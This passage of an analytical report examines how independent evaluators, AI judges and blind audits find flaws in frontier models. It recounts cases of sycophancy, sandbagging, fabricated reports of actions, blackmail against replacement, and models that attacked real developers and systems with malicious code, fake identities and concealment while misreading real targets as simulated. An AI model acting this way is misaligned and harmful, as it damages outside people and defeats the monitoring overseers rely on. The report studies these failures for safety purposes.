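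These disclosures are strong evidence that a developer with a stake in the results doesn't hide everything, but weaker evidence that it reveals enough, because outsiders see only the flaws the company chose to disclose. The re-checks in Gujarat provided the comparison that is missing here, between what was reported and what a second check found.

Like rivals, campaigners gain attention from bad news, and an evaluation group may raise money more easily if people think the danger is great. The Gujarat scheme paid auditors for agreeing with an independent measurement, which discouraged both exaggeration and leniency. An AI evaluator who overstates a risk is much harder to catch, partly because a warning about a future model can seem reasonable for years without coming true. Publishing the evidence lets other people challenge alarming interpretations too, but redactions limit that check.

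### Degrees of evaluator independence

An evaluator can work for a separate organisation and still depend on the developer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is true of METR. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the funder intended the money for METR.

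Gyges's more practical objections are that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR therefore has a reason to be tactful. It has still published criticism that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so dependence has not silenced it, though it might have said something different with guaranteed access.

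The terms of each review matter more than who employs the reviewer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and had no right to approve the industry-wide report, though METR said it had not designed this pilot to hold companies robustly to account. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk assessment team.

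| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Private information from each company | No company could veto the industry-wide report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | The internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had |
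| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Nearly everything the company's own risk team can see | Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis |

The embedded evaluators have more freedom to publish than Jurkovic and colleagues had, although they look the least independent because Anthropic supplies their desks and computers. Anthropic did not use its veto over the October review or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But an unused veto can still influence a review, because reviewers may leave out points they expect the company to reject.

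Freedom to publish is also less useful if the developer chooses what evaluators examine. A reviewer who receives only a finished risk report can criticise its argument, but may never learn about an incident omitted from it. An evaluator who can search the company's records and follow unexpected leads is more likely to find that incident. Full access would still be of little use to an evaluator who needed permission to describe its findings.

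A scheme like Gujarat's could give AI evaluators more of both freedoms. Developers would pay into a common fund, someone else would assign evaluators at random, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year of the experiment. Random assignment would offer little protection in a field where only a few organisations can do the work and many of their staff know one another.

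## Why people with the same assumptions miss the same flaws

Repeating a test can expose an evaluator who slants the results, but it does little to expose a mistake that the second team also makes. Safety researchers who believe that written reasoning always reveals deception may honestly clear a model that deceives users without mentioning it in its reasoning, and ten more researchers with the same belief would clear it too. A researcher who distrusts written reasoning and compares the model's claims with its actions might find the flaw quickly.

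### The chance that two examiners both miss a flaw

Engineers worked out the value of a second examiner while studying redundant software. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and take a majority vote, in the hope that most won't fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that even programs written independently tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) then applied it to the search for faults in a single program.

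For each flaw i, let m_A(i) be the chance that examiner A misses it and m_B(i) the chance that examiner B does. If they work separately, the chance that both miss that flaw is m_A(i) × m_B(i). The average over all flaws is

P(both miss) = M_A × M_B + Cov(m_A, m_B)

where M_A and M_B are the examiners' average miss rates. The covariance is positive if they tend to find the same flaws hard, and negative if the flaws that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

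Suppose each examiner misses 10% of flaws on average. In the first row of the table, every flaw is equally hard to find. In the other two rows, each examiner misses 19% of one half of the flaws and 1% of the other half.

| Flaws that the examiners find hard | M_A × M_B | Covariance | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| The same half | 1% | +0.81% | 1.81% |
| Opposite halves | 1% | −0.81% | 0.19% |

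Suppose two examiners each miss 19% of the half of flaws they find hard and 1% of the half they find easy, and their misses are otherwise independent. If they find the same half hard, they both miss 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.61%, of the hard flaws and 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the easy ones, which averages 1.81%. If they find opposite halves hard, they both miss 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.19%, of all the flaws. A pair that finds the same flaws hard therefore misses nearly ten times as many as a pair that finds opposite flaws hard, although all the examiners are equally good on their own.

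When the same flaws are hard for two examiners to detect, a flaw that one misses is more likely to be a hard one, so the chance that the other also misses it rises from 10% to 18.1%. In the extreme case, every examiner finds the same nine flaws in ten and misses the tenth, so a thousand examiners together would miss 10% of the flaws, just as two would.

A weak examiner can be a better partner for an expert than a second expert. Suppose a novice misses half of all flaws, but only 10% of those the expert finds hard and 90% of those the expert finds easy. Together, the expert and novice miss 1.4% of flaws, while two experts who struggle with the same flaws miss 1.81%.

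Littlewood and colleagues proved that when the same method is applied twice, the chance of missing a fault both times is at least the square of the method's average miss rate, and is higher unless every fault is equally hard to find. They also showed that if two different methods would be equally effective when repeated, it is better to use each once than to use either twice. These results assume that the examiners don't influence each other. Colleagues who discuss their work can talk one another out of a suspicion, so two members of one team may miss more of the same faults than these results predict.

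### Two methods in one group of students

Examiners from the same organisation can have different weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and gave them all the same introduction to signalling. They then taught half to look for faults by reading code and half to look for them by running tests. After exclusions, 27 readers and 36 testers remained. Each student searched two programs, and each program contained eight planted faults based on mistakes that signalling engineers had made.

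The table shows the average share of faults that one student missed and the share that, according to the model, both students in a randomly chosen pair would miss.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if the covariance were zero | 19.4% | 21.7% |

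In Program 2, the readers and testers had largely opposite weaknesses. Only 15% of readers missed one of the faults, compared with 94% of testers. For another fault, the figures were 81% and 28%. In Program 1, their weaknesses overlapped slightly, but a reader paired with a tester would still have done better than two readers or two testers.

Sixteen planted faults are a small sample, and the students didn't work in pairs. But the students came from the same pool and shared their basic training, so the difference in method was probably enough to give the two groups different weaknesses. A company could create some independence of assumptions among its own staff by having them use different methods.

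### Programs that failed together

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs.

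Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry or arithmetic. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but computer rounding makes this false in borderline cases. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain the pattern. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

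The experiment started a long dispute. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the voting method, and his former students. They argued that the class had followed a casual process on a small problem, with too few acceptance tests, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment had found very few identical faults.

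Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. And they said the specification used by the critics had prescribed so much of the design that the critics' programmers had little room to differ. This is one side's account, but Knight and Leveson could also cite a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics had taken part, that reached the same conclusion.

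Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should not calculate the reliability of voting as if failures were independent, but not that voting was useless. Their result concerns people who write programs, and finding someone else's mistake may be easier than avoiding the same mistake. But in a separate study, Leveson and another colleague found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made programs fail together. People who design tests may misunderstand the same things as the people who write the code.

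### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, using models from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

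The most common shared mistake was again geometric. The programs had to work out whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different company's agent often made no difference. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

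Ron and colleagues still consider voting useful because it reduced average failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But a single bad program accounted for more than half of all failures, and two better programs could easily outvote it. Voting offered little protection against shared faults. About a third of the groups failed at least once, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each.

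*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, covering 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

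### AI judges that share the model's mistakes

Developers now use AI for much of their checking. OpenAI used one of its own models to grade its deployment simulations, and Anthropic had Claude review transcripts in its search for further break-ins by Claude models. If a judge makes the same mistakes as the model it judges, it is likely to approve them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they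 both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the scores overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, because shared mistakes counted as correct. The scores also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the first model had made a mistake.

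Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to remove that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the measure

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they agree completely. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to each answer, so it also reflects the models' confidence.

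Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 others' written answers to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model above a Llama model (71% correct versus 67%), although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

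Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so little of this trend can be due to strong models failing only on the hardest questions. The researchers caution that they showed only a correlation between similarity and favourable judgements, and that their measure covers only multiple-choice questions.

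Newer studies have found the same kinds of problem:

- **Favouring relatives.** Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared judges from four families of open models. No judge rated its own answers, but each family's judge supported that family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Differences in quality, as measured by human reviewers, did not explain the effect. Familiar wording may explain part of it, since the judges found text from their own family much easier to predict.
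- **Favouring oneself.** In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every one favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it.
- **Agreeing on the wrong answer.** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

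Some shared biases do go away. Early AI judges often preferred an answer because it came first, or because it came second. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that this bias has almost disappeared from judges released in 2026. But it had been the best-known bias of AI judges for years, so developers could train against it. All five of the 2026 judges in the study still had a bias related to answer length. A bias that developers don't know about may persist through many generations of models.

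A developer can reduce these problems by using a judge from another company, but it shouldn't treat two judges' agreement as two independent opinions. Suppose two AI judges each miss 10% of lies. If their misses were unrelated, 1% of lies would get past both. If the second judge misses half the lies the first one misses, 5% get past both, and a developer that assumed independence would underestimate the number of undetected lies by a factor of five.

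These experiments involve exam questions, code and preferences between answers, so they don't measure how often two judges overlook the same lie or flattery. Overlap could be smaller for alignment flaws if the judges can compare a model's claim with a log of what it did, because they then need less knowledge of their own. It could be larger if both judges learned from similar training data that an evasive or flattering answer is a good one.

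### Searching for planted flaws

In a blind audit, one group hides a flaw in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. This removes one source of shared assumptions, since the auditors don't know what the model's trainers expect it to do. It also lets people know for certain what the auditors missed, which is usually impossible with natural flaws.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit 56 versions of an open model. The researchers gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. Claude investigated each version many times with different sets of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation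 as a success if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone, but in only 30.9% when it could also read conversations that Petri had produced with the model. It did well on different behaviours in the two conditions. With the Petri conversations, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60.

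Across these two behaviours, the formula implies that two chat investigations would both fail about 27% of the time, two Petri investigations 15.4%, and one of each 14.5%. Replacing one of two chat investigations with Petri would help a great deal, but using chat in place of a second Petri investigation would help very little. This is a rough calculation because the two behaviours showed especially large differences between the methods. The auditor was the same model each time, so its different weaknesses came from the tools alone.

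Privileged access had mixed results, helping only when the auditor had a good way to use it. The auditor did best, with a success rate of 58%, when it could make the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format and had a second model to write many varied openings. This requires more control than a chat window gives but no view of the model's internals. The same access without the second model was no better than chat. Tools for reading or altering the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models, but overall none matched the best methods that did not use the internals.

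Human auditors have struggled with a harder version of the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) followed the example of an earlier blind audit by Samuel Marks and colleagues. It studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by doing badly on a test. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of the same size audited them. The first team also gave some of the other three models odd habits to mislead the auditors.

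The auditors first spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In a second phase they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because training sometimes improved the honest models too.

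With privileged access, the auditors found something here that they had not found from outside, but the access didn't make them reliable. One team and five models are too few to establish a success rate, and the opposing team was trying to defeat the auditors' methods, so flaws that arise by accident might be easier to find. The exercise still exposed weaknesses in those methods that the auditors could not have found by using the methods alone. A developer can run such a contest entirely with its own staff, as long as the team hiding the flaw has a real incentive to win and keeps the flaw secret.

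### Outside evaluators from the same circle

Critics of third-party evaluation object that the evaluators are not really outsiders. The two teams in the sandbagging study drew on researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. METR has acknowledged social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies. People in this small field read the same papers, move between the same employers and use the same tools, some of which the developers built. They may agree about what deception looks like because they learned it from one another.

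The objection is partly right. An evaluator who shares a developer's definition of deception tends to overlook whatever the definition leaves out. Ron and colleagues traced some of the joint failures in their experiment to an ambiguous passage in the specification, which led programs to differ from the reference program in the same way. A vague definition of an alignment flaw could lead a company's own testers and an outside team to make the same mistake.

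A second examiner still helps when its assumptions partly overlap with the first's. In the example at the start of this section, adding an examiner who found exactly the same flaws hard cut the share of missed flaws from 10% to 1.81%. An evaluator from the same circle can also have independent interests. In Gujarat, changing incentives made the same audit firms more truthful without any change in their expertise.

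Hiring people from other fields might not solve the problem either. Knight and Leveson's programmers included graduates in astronomy, biology and management science, and their programs still shared faults. A difficult problem can mislead people with very different educations. Ordinary users are further from the field than any professional evaluator and meet situations that specialists don't think to create, but most can't recognise sandbagging or a false statement about a tool.

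Affiliations and CVs are therefore poor evidence of independent assumptions. A better test would be to measure how much the flaws that different teams miss overlap, as in the railway experiment. A developer could commission models with a range of planted flaws, have its own staff and several outside teams search them separately, and record which flaws each group missed. It could then hire the team whose misses overlapped least with those of its staff, even if another team had found more flaws in total. Even a skilled outside team would add little if it had the same weaknesses as the developer's staff.

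Such a test would cost far more than comparing CVs, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. It also covers only the kinds of flaw its designers thought to plant, so it can't reveal a blind spot they share with all the participants.

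## Who found known flaws in frontier models, and how

Natural flaws, unlike planted ones, aren't known in advance, but companies and outside testers have described in some detail how several were found in frontier models (the most capable models of their time). For each flaw, we can ask who triggered it, after how much use, who recognised it and with what access, what the developer already knew, and what the developer did. The person credited with finding a flaw was often responsible for only one of those steps.

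### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. To prepare an update, staff tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

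In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI described how the update passed its review. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour. In a trial with a small number of users, ratings, choices between pairs of replies and patterns of use suggested that people liked the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery.

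OpenAI had good metrics for the model but also a vague unease about it, and chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The model now flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

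At one conversation per user per week, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have held roughly 200 million conversations between Thursday and Sunday. The flaw was common enough to be found in far fewer. People in the small trial had presumably encountered it too, and they rated the model favourably.

The release added a different kind of report. Suppose, with invented figures, that 55% of people prefer the flattering version, 45% prefer the old one, and 1 person in 200 finds the flattery alarming. A trial with 10,000 people would show a ten-point preference for the new version, and the average would hide the 50 people who were alarmed. After a release to 500 million people, 2.5 million would be alarmed, and they could explain why in their own words and show one another the replies. A larger trial wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same ten-point preference more precisely.

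Ratings from a very large number of users probably also helped to cause the flaw that users later exposed. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that ratings can favour agreeable replies. In its first account, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and it thanked the people who had spoken up. Users give a thumbs-up to a single reply moments after reading it, but they can complain about a pattern they noticed over a week of conversations.

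This case is weaker evidence that independent assumptions matter. The testers who felt uneasy were OpenAI's own model designers, who the company says had absorbed its written specification for how models should behave. They partly recognised the flaw, and the company overruled them. A test for flattery would probably have settled the matter before launch, whoever ran it. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding one to its launch process and would block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Staff testing would have been a poor way to discover that variety of use.

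### Two warnings before release

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 before its public release in May 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that this version schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had encountered. It tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future instances of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic itself disclosed this advice in the model's safety report.

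Apollo's tests put the model in situations where deception would help it reach a goal. In the safety report, Anthropic said Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had already seen in the early version. It attributed most of the behaviour to the model deferring too readily to harmful standing instructions, a fault Anthropic had not yet fixed. Apollo thought this version wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

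Apollo therefore confirmed a problem that Anthropic knew about, at least in outline. It also gave a blunt recommendation, which may have been easier because it had no product to launch. It is hard to judge whether the recommendation changed anything, since Anthropic might have fixed the fault anyway. Anthropic itself found the flaw in Opus 4 that attracted the most attention. In one of its tests, the model read fictional emails saying that it would be replaced and that an engineer was having an affair, and several times it tried to blackmail the engineer.

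Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 in the same spring and found that it made up actions it had taken to reach its answers. In one conversation, o3 wrote that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its reply, though it had no means of doing either.

OpenAI already had a related warning from PersonQA, its test of knowledge about people. On that test, o3 made up answers to 33% of questions, about twice the rate of the earlier o1 (16%) and o3-mini (14.8%). These figures come from *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025), an anonymous blog's copy of a news item. PersonQA could not have revealed the behaviour that Transluce found, though, because it doesn't test whether a model accurately reports what it has just done.

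According to The Decoder, METR also tested o3 for three weeks before release and found reward hacking in about 1–2% of its test cases. By the 3/p rule, testers need only 150 to 300 attempts for a 95% chance of triggering a flaw that common. Small teams can find such flaws without any public use if someone checks the results with enough suspicion.

Users came across o3's fabrications after its release. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, complained that the model "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts", in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar*. Wildeford knew more about AI than most users, but he needed no special access to notice the fabrications because he knew what his own emails should have said. GPT-5.4 still lied about its tools in about 1 in 500 real ChatGPT replies, according to OpenAI's later simulation study.

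### Mythos 5 and a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its most serious case by accident in July 2026, while measuring hacking skill. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a hidden piece of data. Staff ran seven models 122 times in all, including 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They deliberately left internet access on, and they used the models without the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

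In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

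This began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the agents as they worked, so an agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, refused the code. A member of the public also grew suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Both recognised that the code was malicious, while AISI identified it as the work of a model under test.

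AISI acknowledged that its own design had contributed to this behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without exceeding its permitted scope. The agent also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But it behaved this way even in some runs where it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

The public had little chance of finding this flaw. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only through an invitation programme. AISI has since searched about 40,000 of its older test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

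### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for AISI. They had privileged access, including to the models' full written reasoning and to versions without the hacking filters.

On a long task, the software that runs an agent periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Each model continued the task from there for up to 50 turns, while another model generated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 225 trials on each of ten models, 25 at each of nine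 levels of added information. Separately, they asked each model direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But when it simply resumed the task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 trials. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials. An evaluator who had only interviewed the model would have recorded sensible answers and missed the flaw.

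Järviniemi and colleagues also compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep one. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They called the pattern "motivated reasoning" because the errors always favoured continuing the task. Such written reasoning can mislead anyone who relies on it to judge a model's intentions.

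UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) in October, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same day. XenoSpectrum reported that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Their agreement is weaker corroboration than two independent assessments would be, because they had worked closely together, shared transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI has arranged for METR to review the incident.

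### How later models behaved

To test whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
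| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse as they became more capable. Neither trend is as clear as the percentages suggest. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often, so they may just have been better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected practical obstacles, and a more capable successor might not be stopped by them. Even without these complications, a model that made no attempts in 300 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 1%.

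In its September assessment of the break-ins in its own tests, Anthropic (2026) reported much worse figures from a different simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. For Mythos 5.1, that is a hundred times the rate AISI found. The choice of scenario mattered more than who ran the test. Anthropic had set a task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, which probably explains much of the gap.

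### Flaws that Anthropic found first

Anthropic had triggered similar behaviour in Mythos 5 itself. In one of the company's four break-ins, the model found during a hacking exercise that it could reach the internet. It looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It eventually found a free email provider, opened an account and uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

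Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the company's disclosure on 30 July. Anthropic runs tests of this kind before release, and Mythos 5 came out in June, so the incident had probably gone unnoticed for at least a month. Another of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. AISI took three days to notice its own incident, and the newsletter Obsolete remarked in *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* that AISI had acted faster than Anthropic. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AISI was monitoring a connection it had opened on purpose, whereas Anthropic believed its tests had no connection.

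Anthropic's alignment audit before release gave no warning either. People were looking for misbehaviour in the audit, but it had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether the environment was real, so q in the formula for repair was zero. The company's tests of hacking ability created that situation by mistake, and the misbehaviour happened there. Those tests were meant to measure skill, so r was close to zero.

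Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins mainly to the setup mistake and to Claude's belief that its targets were simulated. By September it had re-run parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and said it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. AISI reached a very similar view of its own incident a month later. A developer can evidently correct a convenient first interpretation, although Anthropic did so while METR was preparing to investigate the same transcripts.

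Anthropic also searched its training records, which AISI didn't have, and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and more alignment training reduced it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had favoured convenient conclusions, but they lacked the information to check. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack because they treated the model's talk of a simulation as true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out its response to the incidents, including more thorough monitoring and stricter rules for partners who test models without filters.

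In an earlier case, Anthropic found the flaw without outsiders: its staff triggered it during ordinary work, and monitoring revealed it. Anthropic had run a 24-hour alignment review before allowing staff to use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic has described the model taking reckless steps to finish a task, such as searching running programs for users' credentials. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's safety report, records that Anthropic did not see the most severe behaviour in the final version. On a test of destructive actions, that version failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25% for Opus 4.5.

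### The cases side by side

| Flaw | Who triggered it | Use before recognition | Who recognised it, and with what access | What the developer already knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Trial users, then the public | About three days of public use | Some staff in part, then users with ordinary access | Staff had discussed the risk but had no launch test for it | Withdrawal within days, new launch rules |
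| Scheming by an early Opus 4 | Apollo and Anthropic, in tests | No public use | Both, using an early version | Much the same behaviour | Apollo advised against deployment |
| o3's invented actions | Transluce, in tests | No public use | Transluce, using a pre-release version, and later users | The model invented facts more often than its predecessors | Similar flaws in later models |
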